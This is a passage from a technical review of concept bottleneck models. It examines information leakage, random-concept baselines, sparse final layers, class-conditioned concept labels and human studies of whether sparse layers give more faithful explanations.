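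The scores evidently carry class information that the phrases don't describe. This is called information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines it using mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score has task leakage if it reveals more about the class than the concept's true label does, and inter-concept leakage if it reveals more about some other concept than that label does. Picking out one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no label such as "red beak" can reveal at most one bit about the species, while a score with many decimal places can reveal all 7.6.

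Scores for real concept names also leak information about the class. Yan and colleagues report 47.38% accuracy on CUB from human yes-or-no labels for all 312 annotated attributes, and 52.60% from CLIP's scores for the same attributes. Yet Panousis and Marcos found that such scores, even from a larger CLIP model, barely detect whether an attribute is present. Noise in the human labels explains some of this, but CLIP's scores probably also contain information about the species other than the attributes.

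### Why random concepts work with a dense layer

Srivastava and colleagues proved how much an untrained concept layer can preserve. Take any linear class score $f(z)=w\cdot z+b$ computed directly from an embedding $z$ of $d$ numbers. Replace the embedding with $k$ concept scores $W_cz$, where every entry of $W_c$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and fit the best linear layer to those scores. The expected squared error in reproducing $f$ is then

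$$E(k)\ \le\ \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embedding, and $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$ is its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the direction in which embeddings differ most. This eigenvalue is unrelated to the penalty strength λ.

The proof has three steps. If the new layer has weights $\tilde w$, it computes $\tilde w\cdot W_cz=(W_c^\top\tilde w)\cdot z$, and its bias can absorb any constant difference from $f$. The squared error that remains is

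$$(w-W_c^\top\tilde w)^\top\,\Sigma\,(w-W_c^\top\tilde w)\ \le\ \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\,\lVert w-W_c^\top\tilde w\rVert_2^2 .$$

Next, $W_c^\top\tilde w$ can be any linear combination of the $k$ concept directions. The best choice is the projection of $w$ onto the space they span, so only the part of $w$ outside that space is lost. Finally, normally distributed directions are equally likely to point any way in the embedding space, so they span a random subspace. On average, the part of $w$ inside this subspace has a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length, and the remaining $1-k/d$ is lost. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the directions span the whole embedding space with probability 1 and nothing is lost.

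CLIP's ResNet-50 has an embedding of 1,024 numbers. With no concepts, the bound is $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, and 512 random concepts halve it. If the embedding varied equally in every direction, the bound would be exact, and 512 random concepts would reproduce half the variance of each class score, while 1,024 would reproduce all of it.

In practice, random concepts do better than the theorem guarantees. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) scored CIFAR-10 images against random dictionary phrases, using a CLIP model with 512-number embeddings. A dense layer reached 63.46% accuracy with eight phrases, 89.78% with 64 and 92.63% with 512, compared with 94.59% for a linear classifier on the embedding itself. At 64 phrases, the theorem guarantees only that the error bound shrinks by an eighth. Accuracy can still be high because separating ten classes takes at most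 nine directions in the embedding, and a classifier only needs to rank the right class first, not reproduce its score.

### What changes with few weights

The reconstruction works by cancellation. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, a class score should equal $z_1$, and the two random concepts are $z_1+2z_2$ and $3z_1-z_2$. One seventh of the first concept plus two sevenths of the second is exactly $z_1$, because the $z_2$ parts cancel. If either weight is set to zero, they no longer cancel. With a 1,024-number embedding, an exact reconstruction generally needs about 1,024 nonzero weights for every class.

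Five concepts fixed in advance would capture on average 5/1,024 of the squared length of $w$, or about 0.5%. A sparse solver does better because it can search the vocabulary for the five most useful concepts for each class, which the theorem doesn't cover. A rough calculation suggests that this search alone wouldn't make the random layer accurate. In an embedding that varies equally in all directions, the best five of 1,024 random concepts would capture around 5% of a class score's variance.

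This is the basis for the claim by Srivastava and colleagues that a low NEC controls leakage. They tested the claim with an untrained layer of random concepts, using the same protocol as for the trained models. The layer had 512 to 4,096 concepts, depending on the dataset. Each pair of columns below gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy over NECs from 5 to 30.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random: 5 | Random: average | Label-free: 5 | Label-free: average | VLG-CBM: 5 | VLG-CBM: average |
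|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.55 | 77.45 | 84.05 | 85.43 | 88.55 | 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.52 | 47.21 | 56.52 | 62.24 | 65.73 | 66.48 |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.04 | 39.63 | 52.88 | 62.24 | 59.74 | 62.70 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 61.97 | 60.30 | 67.92 | 73.15 | 73.98 |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.37 | 40.13 | 31.35 | 52.70 | 60.38 | 66.03 |
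| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91 | 73.44 | 53.51 | 69.11 | 75.79 | 75.82 |

On ImageNet with its own backbone, the label-free model beats random concepts by 6 points on average and by almost 19 at an NEC of 5. On CIFAR-10, the margins are 8 points on average and 16.5 at an NEC of 5. Accuracy therefore distinguishes real concepts from arbitrary ones better at a low NEC than at a high one. It is still far from a reliable test, because a model using five random directions per class correctly classifies 41.49% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

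With a CLIP backbone, LM4CV is less accurate than random concepts at an NEC of 5 on all four datasets, but this again reflects its dense final layer more than its concepts.

Wang and Paschke applied the elastic net directly to random phrases. They kept 60 of them on CIFAR-10, set α to 0.9 and raised λ, which they divide by the number of concepts times the number of classes, as in post-hoc models:

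| λ | Accuracy with 60 random phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.20 |
| 0.1 | 84.53 |
| 0.3 | 75.84 |
| 0.5 | 70.02 |
| 0.7 | 56.02 |
| 0.9 | 38.75 |

Without a penalty, a post-hoc model using relevant concepts from ConceptNet was only about two points more accurate than the model using random phrases. At λ = 0.8 and α = 0.99, the ConceptNet model had an NEC of 5 and still reached 85.85% accuracy, while the random-phrase model reached 37.29% at λ = 0.8.

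Some of the nearly 50-point gap may come from the penalty itself. Wang and Paschke don't give the NEC of the penalized random layers, which could be well below 5. They also seem to have used raw CLIP similarities. Similarities to irrelevant phrases probably vary less between images, and without standardization the penalty affects such scores more. The results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs at λ = 0.6.

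Wang and Paschke's own proposal limits leakage by arranging the classes in a decision tree built from CLIP embeddings and giving each branching point its own small set of concepts. On CIFAR-10, this model reaches 76.46% with 60 random phrases and 91.59% with meaningful concepts. A flat layer reaches 89.20% with the random phrases. Wang and Paschke treat the tree's 15-point gain as a measure of how much it relies on meaning, but much of the gain may come from how they selected the concepts. They chose the meaningful concepts with a lasso fitted to the class labels, and when they drew from the same candidates at random, accuracy fell from 92.26% to 81.25%.

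### The linearity objection

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate the problem in the architecture. In label-free models and VLG-CBM, the concept layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix and the final layer multiplies the result by another. Apart from standardization and biases, which don't change the argument, the class scores are

$$y=W\,(W_cz)=(WW_c)\,z,$$

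which is a single linear map of the embedding. Such a model, they argue, can bypass its concepts and act as an ordinary linear classifier.

The tests used Places365 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan" made almost no difference to the linear model. In one demonstration, the concepts came from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and accuracy on ImageNet100 was still above 85%.

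The algebra is right, but it makes the choice of concepts irrelevant only if $W$ can be any matrix. The test used 2,500 random strings on a backbone whose embedding has 2,048 numbers. If the strings behave like random directions, the theorem already implies that a dense layer loses no accuracy. When each row of $W$ has five nonzero weights, each row of $WW_c$ can combine only five concept directions, so the directions the concept layer provides matter a great deal. Tapli and colleagues include an elastic-net penalty but don't report how many weights remain nonzero, so their result is best read as a warning about dense or nearly dense layers.

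Their remedy is to build the concept layer from two linear maps with a ReLU between them, which sets negative values to zero. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, so the new layer is sensitive to the concept set. But accuracy is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so a good deal of class information still passes through the layer.

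The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues raise it to 85.56% through distillation, training the final layer to imitate the class scores of a linear classifier on the embedding. This also trains the final layer to recover whatever information the embedding contains, whether or not it corresponds to a named concept, and Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models need further checks for leakage.

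### Why random concepts win on CUB

The last row of the baseline table casts doubt on the claim that a low NEC controls leakage. With a backbone trained to recognize bird species, random concepts reach 68.91% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.51% for the label-free model. This is within eight points of the original network's 76.70%, even though the random concepts are unnamed, untrained and connected to birds only through the backbone.

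Part of the explanation is that the random layer has a larger vocabulary, with 512 concepts compared with about 210 for the label-free model. The scores for GPT-3's bird phrases also tend to rise and fall together across images, so five of them may be more redundant than five random directions.

The backbone probably matters more. With CLIP, 512 random concepts reach only 25.37% on CUB, and the label-free model beats them. Training a backbone on the 200 species pushes photographs of the same species together and different species apart, so most of the variation in its embedding is between species, and almost any direction separates some species from others. The calculation that gave 5% for the best five random concepts assumed equal variation in all directions, which is far from true of this embedding.

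NEC also limits the number of scores a class may use without limiting how much each score reveals. An extreme example makes the difference plain. Number the classes from 1 to 200, and suppose that a single concept score $s$ happens to lie close to the number of the correct class. Give class $r$ the weight $r$ and the bias $-r^2/2$, so that

$$y_r=rs-\frac{r^2}{2}=\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{(s-r)^2}{2}.$$

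The class whose number is closest to $s$ always has the highest score. At $s=3.1$, classes 2, 3 and 4 score 4.2, 4.8 and 4.4, so the layer predicts class 3. This layer has an NEC of 1 and separates all 200 classes. An elastic net would never produce such large weights, but the example shows that no limit on the NEC can rule out leakage.

So the theorem supports a narrower claim than the one Srivastava and colleagues make. A low NEC blocks one kind of leakage, in which many arbitrary scores jointly rebuild the embedding. It does little against scores that are individually informative about the class. High accuracy at an NEC of 5 is therefore evidence about the concepts only when compared with a random baseline that has the same backbone and a similar vocabulary. Compared with random concepts, VLG-CBM is almost 32 points more accurate on ImageNet with its own backbone and about 7 points more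 accurate on CUB, while the label-free model is 15 points less accurate on CUB.

### Whether VLG-CBM's concepts are copies of classes

VLG-CBM loses very little accuracy as its final layer gets sparser. On ImageNet it scores 73.15% at an NEC of 5 and 73.98% on average, and on CUB the two figures differ by 0.03 points. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to better concept labels, but there is a less flattering explanation involving how they obtained those labels.

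A language model wrote a list of candidate concepts for each class. The object detector Grounding DINO then searched each training image for only the concepts listed for that image's class. A concept got a positive label if the detector found it with a confidence above 0.15, and every other concept got a negative label. If "long orange bill" is on the list for only one species, photographs of all other species count as negative examples, even when they show a long orange bill.

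De Santis and colleagues object that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. To test this on CUB, they replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza", and ran the official VLG-CBM code unchanged. The "bird" prefix made the detector more likely to find something. The model came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, meaning that one or two nonsense concepts accounted for 95% of a typical class score.

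The result also explains why the random baseline of Srivastava and colleagues didn't reveal the problem. Their baseline uses a random, untrained concept layer, so it can only expose information that survives an arbitrary projection of the embedding. In the "bird pizza" test, class information enters through the training labels. Once each class has its own detector, one nonzero weight per class is enough, so lowering the NEC doesn't prevent the problem.

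Other evidence fits the objection. When Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's human annotations, recall was 97% and precision 72%. A detector that marks most of the concepts it is queried for as present would produce similar numbers, and if the queries depended on the image's class, its labels would come close to class labels. In the VLG-CBM models that Schrodi and colleagues trained, a typical concept in use had a nonzero weight for only one or two classes, although a sparse layer over a large vocabulary could show the same pattern even if the objection were wrong.

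De Santis and colleagues then reran the method with the detector checking every concept on every image. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words, and the usual trade-off between accuracy and sparsity returned. With real concepts, this version reached 69.12% at an NCC of 5, while the original reached 75.79% under a stricter limit, an NEC of 5. At low NCC, real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random words.

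This drop of nearly seven points can't be attributed to leakage alone, because asking about every concept on every image also gives the detector many more chances to make mistakes, and the concept layer then learns from noisier labels. On test images labeled the same way, the layer's scores ranked a positive image above a negative one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more reliable labeler might keep more of the accuracy without class-conditioned questions. The random-word test is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this weakness.

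Srivastava and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. They could point out that giving a whole class the same concept labels is common practice on CUB, but each CUB attribute applies to many species, so none identifies a class by itself. VLG-CBM's concept scores may also track what their names mean, but the flat accuracy curve is no evidence that they do, because nonsense words produce one too.

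M-CBM, the model that De Santis and colleagues propose, passes the same test only at high sparsity. At NCCs from 3 to 5, it is clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words. From an NCC of about 10 upward, the two accuracies are similar, which they attribute to leakage. They also concede that accuracy with random words is far above chance at every NCC, so limiting the NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

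### Where the class information comes from

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, 2026) suggests how much accuracy the annotated concepts can support on their own. Classifiers trained on the per-image annotations reach about 37%, while species predictions from a ResNet-50's concept scores reach 72%. In training, all images of a species get the same concept labels, and roughly 18% of these labels contradict the image's own annotation. The 37% result makes it unlikely that a model with these attributes gets above 70% by recognizing them, but it isn't a ceiling for every vocabulary, since the annotations are noisy and GPT-3's phrases describe other features.

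Most of the excess accuracy arises because the backbone processes the whole image. Saralajew restricted the ResNet-50 to small local patches, so a score for "curved beak" could no longer depend on the rest of the bird. The species accuracy achievable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Training the concept layer jointly with the species labels raised species accuracy again but made the concept scores less accurate.

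Another restriction is to pass on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, which limits each score to one bit. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares this with passing on probabilities, using dense final layers and annotated or generated concept labels. Switching from probabilities to binary concepts lowered accuracy from 67.54% to 67.26% on CUB and from 39.33% to 38.02% on CIFAR-100. These are small drops, and the restriction would prevent a model from packing 200 classes into one score. It wouldn't help against class-conditioned labels, because a final layer with one weight per class can still predict the class from a binary copy of each class.

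## Whether sparser layers give better explanations

A list of five concepts is a poor explanation if concepts left off the list determined the class, even if every score accurately measures the concept it is named for. A sparse layer is supposed to prevent this and to help people understand the model. The studies that tested whether it helps people seem at first to disagree.

### How much of the decision a short list covers

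An ImageNet layer trained to be sparse loses far less accuracy than a dense one when each keeps only its ten largest weights per class, as the section on the elastic net showed. Wong and colleagues ran the same test on other image and text networks, keeping five features per class for text. They also tested the networks using only the features they had left out.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: largest only | Dense: the rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: largest only | Sparse: the rest |
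|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Movie review sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

The "rest" columns show whether a layer depends on the features on its list. On Places-10, ten features per class are enough for the dense layer, but it does almost as well without them, so listing those ten would wrongly suggest that the model depends on them. The sparse layer's accuracy falls to chance without its ten features.

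The size of the sparse layer's advantage depends on the network. The dense layer loses less than five points with the wider network. Even the sparse layer loses 14 points with the network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its images, probably because the sparse layer there uses many more than ten features per class.

The sparse layer also failed in three of twelve tests on abusive comments, with exactly 50% accuracy when only its five largest weights were kept. Half of the test comments were abusive, so a layer that gives every comment the same label gets 50%. If the bias stayed the same after the other weights were removed, the cause may be a misplaced threshold rather than a lack of information in the five features.

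Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on concept models for CUB. They kept only the five largest weights per class and measured the percentage of predictions that changed. It was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, 49.21% for the label-free model, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV.

VLG-CBM's result was almost guaranteed because its layer already had an average of five weights per class, so pruning could affect only the few classes with more. Any model trained to an NEC of 5 would score close to zero. The label-free model's result is more useful. In its standard form, that model has 25 to 35 weights per class, which most papers would call sparse, yet the five largest don't reproduce half of its decisions.

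The test keeps the concepts with the largest weights, while an explanation of one image normally lists those with the largest contributions, so the two lists can differ. Even a list with high coverage can favor a class the model doesn't predict. Suppose the listed concepts give class A 4.0 points and class B 3.5, and the unlisted concepts add 1.0 to A and 2.0 to B. The lists cover 80% of A's score and 64% of B's. A scores higher on the listed concepts, but the model predicts B because B's total is 5.5 and A's is 5.0.

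Printed explanations vary in how much of the total contribution their listed concepts cover. For one bird photograph, the label-free model's top five contributions add up to 7.10 and the others to 4.22, so the list covers about 63% of the total. LaBo's top five contribute 0.02 each, and the rest add up to 41.25. For another bird, LM4CV's largest contribution is +141.48, for "long, straight orange bill", but the unlisted concepts add up to −257.02, so a reader of the list would not see that most of the evidence on it cancels out.

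Srivastava and colleagues then refitted all three models to an NEC of 5. The listed concepts now accounted for nearly all of each decision, but many were still wrong or useless as explanations. LaBo's explanation for one yellow bird included a yellow head being "a sign of maturity and wisdom" and a series of high, thin "peeps", which a photograph can't show.

A list can also have high coverage because of concepts that matter for every class. *FaCT* describes a test that deletes concepts from a different kind of model in order of their contribution. At one of the middle layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts would appear near the top of every explanation without showing why the model chose one class over another.

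### Guessing what the model will choose

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to predict the model's behavior. They used the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose features are easier to visualize, and its sparse layer, which has about 39 features per class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five of the features the layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that strongly activates it.

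The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the hidden class. Each type of layer was tested on about 1,000 tasks, with five workers per task, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the group's answer. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Photograph with the highest probability | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
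|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The last row covers the cases where the photograph the model scored highest doesn't show the hidden class. Workers with the sparse layer still did much better than chance in these cases, so they were using the model's features and not just matching pictures of the same object.

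The design favors the sparse layer in one respect. Workers saw five features drawn at random from those whose weights were at least 5% of the class's largest. Five features are a reasonable sample of the sparse layer's 39, but a dense layer can have far more above that cutoff. Showing the features with the five largest weights might have helped the dense layer, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the ten largest dense weights in this kind of network give only 29% accuracy, compared with 46% for the ten largest sparse weights.

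The task was also fairly easy. The right photograph ranked in the top 0.01% of test images for the class, and the closest alternative ranked between the top 1% and 2%. Workers with the sparse layer still got more than a third of the tasks wrong.

### Judging which explanation is more reasonable

Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers an ImageNet photograph with two explanations of the same correct prediction and asked them to choose the more reasonable one. Each explanation was a list of five concept names, without weights or contributions. The study compared the label-free model with three others on 350 photographs, with three raters per comparison, for 3,150 ratings in all.

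Making the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 sparse did not make its explanations more convincing to raters. The label-free model was compared with others, including two ordinary ResNet-50s whose features were named automatically, one with a dense final layer and one with a sparse one. Raters preferred the label-free model's explanations 64.2% of the time against the dense network and 65.2% against the sparse one. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed workers who had given inconsistent answers, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%.

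The third comparison was with the label-free model itself, given a dense final layer. Sparsity again made little difference, contrary to what Oikarinen and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the top five concepts are often similar in both versions, but account for 60–70% of a sparse decision and only a few percent of a dense one. The raters couldn't see this because the lists didn't show what was left out.

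One of their examples fits this account only in part. For a photograph of a toy poodle, the dense model's largest contributions include "a ram", "a cygnet" and "a marshmallow", which do not look like a sensible list. But the model misclassified that photograph as a miniature poodle, so it could not have been in the study, which used only images that all four models classified correctly.

The two studies are compatible because they gave people different tasks. Guessing a model's choice requires features that account for much of the decision, and a few features from a dense layer don't. People judging whether a list is reasonable only have to compare the names with the photograph. Raters most often gave relevance to the image as their reason (about 80% of the time), and only about 30% chose "more informative". Sparsity thus makes a short list more faithful to the model without making it look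 more plausible. A short list from a dense model is therefore more dangerous, since it can look just as good while leaving out nearly everything that went into the decision.

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with VLG-CBM, using 200 images per competitor and three raters per image. On a scale where 3 means equally reasonable and 5 means that VLG-CBM is strongly better, it scored 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV. With 600 ratings per competitor, the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a third of a step on the scale. They left out LaBo because its top five concepts account for so little of its predictions.

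This result can't be attributed to sparsity, because VLG-CBM also uses different concept labels. The leakage described in the previous section may even have improved the result. When a concept acts as a class detector, the explanation includes phrases written for the predicted class, and these will usually look reasonable beside the photograph.

Panousis and Marcos showed participants up to 70 active concepts, green if they supported the prediction and red if they opposed it, and asked whether the model was right. Models that did well on their combined measure of accuracy, sparsity and correct concepts tended to have a few dominant, relevant concepts. Other models produced a mixture of green and red that made the prediction look arbitrary. In one example from SUN, an L1 penalty left 20 concepts active, 10 of them correct, while Bernoulli gates left 54 active, 11 of them correct.

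None of these studies had people predict the outputs of dense and sparse layers over the same named concepts. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether sparser layers give better explanations in concept bottleneck models.

### Acting on an explanation

An accurate explanation of a model should also help someone change its output. Wong and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. They picked a word that supported the predicted sentiment through one feature, and replaced it with a word that pushes the same feature the other way. For example, they changed "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis". These swaps reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

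Sparse layers also exposed a bias in a model trained to detect abusive comments without penalizing mentions of identity groups. Its features for harmless comments included many identity words. When "christianity" was added to the end of abusive comments, the sparse version classified them as harmless 74.4% of the time and the original dense version 62.2% of the time, so the bias was mostly present in the original too.

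Oikarinen and colleagues edited their ImageNet model by hand. They looked for mistakes where the concept scores seemed right but the weights led to the wrong class, such as a hamper classified as a shopping basket. They then chose a concept that separates the two classes, here "made of rope or string". They raised its weight for the right class and lowered it for the wrong one by the same amount,

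$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta a+m}{2s_j},$$

where $\Delta a$ is the wrong class's lead, $m$ is the margin by which the right class should win, and $s_j$ is the concept's score on the image. With a lead of 0.6, a margin of 0.2 and a score of 2.0, each weight moves by 0.2.

Five such edits changed ten weights. They corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The true gain is probably smaller, because helpful edits seem to have been selected using the same validation images. The formula would work equally well in a dense layer, but sparsity makes it easier to decide beforehand which weight is at fault. That is much harder when thousands of concepts contribute.

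### What a negative weight means

The crowdsourced study of the label-free model left out every concept with a negative weight or a negative score, to avoid confusing the raters. Its results therefore don't cover the "NOT" concepts, which make up almost a quarter of that model's top-five contributions on CUB.

The size of a "NOT" contribution depends strongly on how common the concept is. Suppose a yes-or-no concept is present in 10% of training images. After standardization, it scores +3 when present and −0.33 when absent. With a weight of −1, its presence lowers the class score by 3 points, while its absence raises it by only 0.33. If the concept is instead present in 90% of images, its absence scores −3, which raises the class score by 3 points with the same weight. Large "NOT" contributions therefore tend to come from the absence of something common. "NOT a brown and white color scheme",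 the label-free model's top concept for one bird, fits this pattern.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* makes the comparison with the average explicit by splitting a class score into the score of an average image and a contribution from each concept's difference from its average probability. Several of the top contributions in its CUB example still come from absent concepts, so a better definition of "NOT" doesn't eliminate explanations based on absence.

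The sign of a weight also depends on the other classes. In the toy model at the start, the weights for stripes were 1.2 for zebra, 0 for tiger and −0.8 for horse. Adding 0.8 to all three gives 2.0, 0.8 and 0. The predicted probabilities stay the same for every image, but stripes no longer count against any class. The elastic net selects the original weights because their absolute values add up to 2.0 instead of 2.8. In general, the L1 sum is smallest when a concept's median weight across the classes is zero. A negative weight therefore means that the concept is weaker evidence for this class than for the median class.

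Negative weights therefore describe the other classes the model has to rule out. The label-free weights for "automobile" on CIFAR-10 include "NOT a tail" and "NOT large antlers", which are useful only because the other classes include horses and deer. Javadi and colleagues show the same effect in a model that learns classes in phases. As new bird species were added, the model kept its positive concepts for the tree swallow and gained more "NOT" concepts. The positive weights are therefore the better place to start when finding out what the model looks for in a tree swallow.

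### Different concepts, same accuracy

GPT-3's output varies between runs, so Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concept list again and retrained the model. The new list had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. For one photograph, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models but contributed different amounts.

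When Javadi and colleagues removed a random half of the concepts before training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.8% to 67.5%. With a quarter kept, it was 65.5%. A CUB model trained with half the concepts could no longer use "blue head" and "small, forked tail" for the tree swallow, so it used "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" instead.

Javadi and colleagues regard these as related concepts that keep the explanation meaningful, but tree swallows have dark eyes, so the score named "blue eyes" is probably responding to the blue feathers around them. That makes the new explanation false even though the prediction is right. A sparse layer is especially prone to such substitutions because it tends to keep only one of several correlated concepts. Training on several regenerated lists would show which concepts recur, and those are safer to rely on than any single list.
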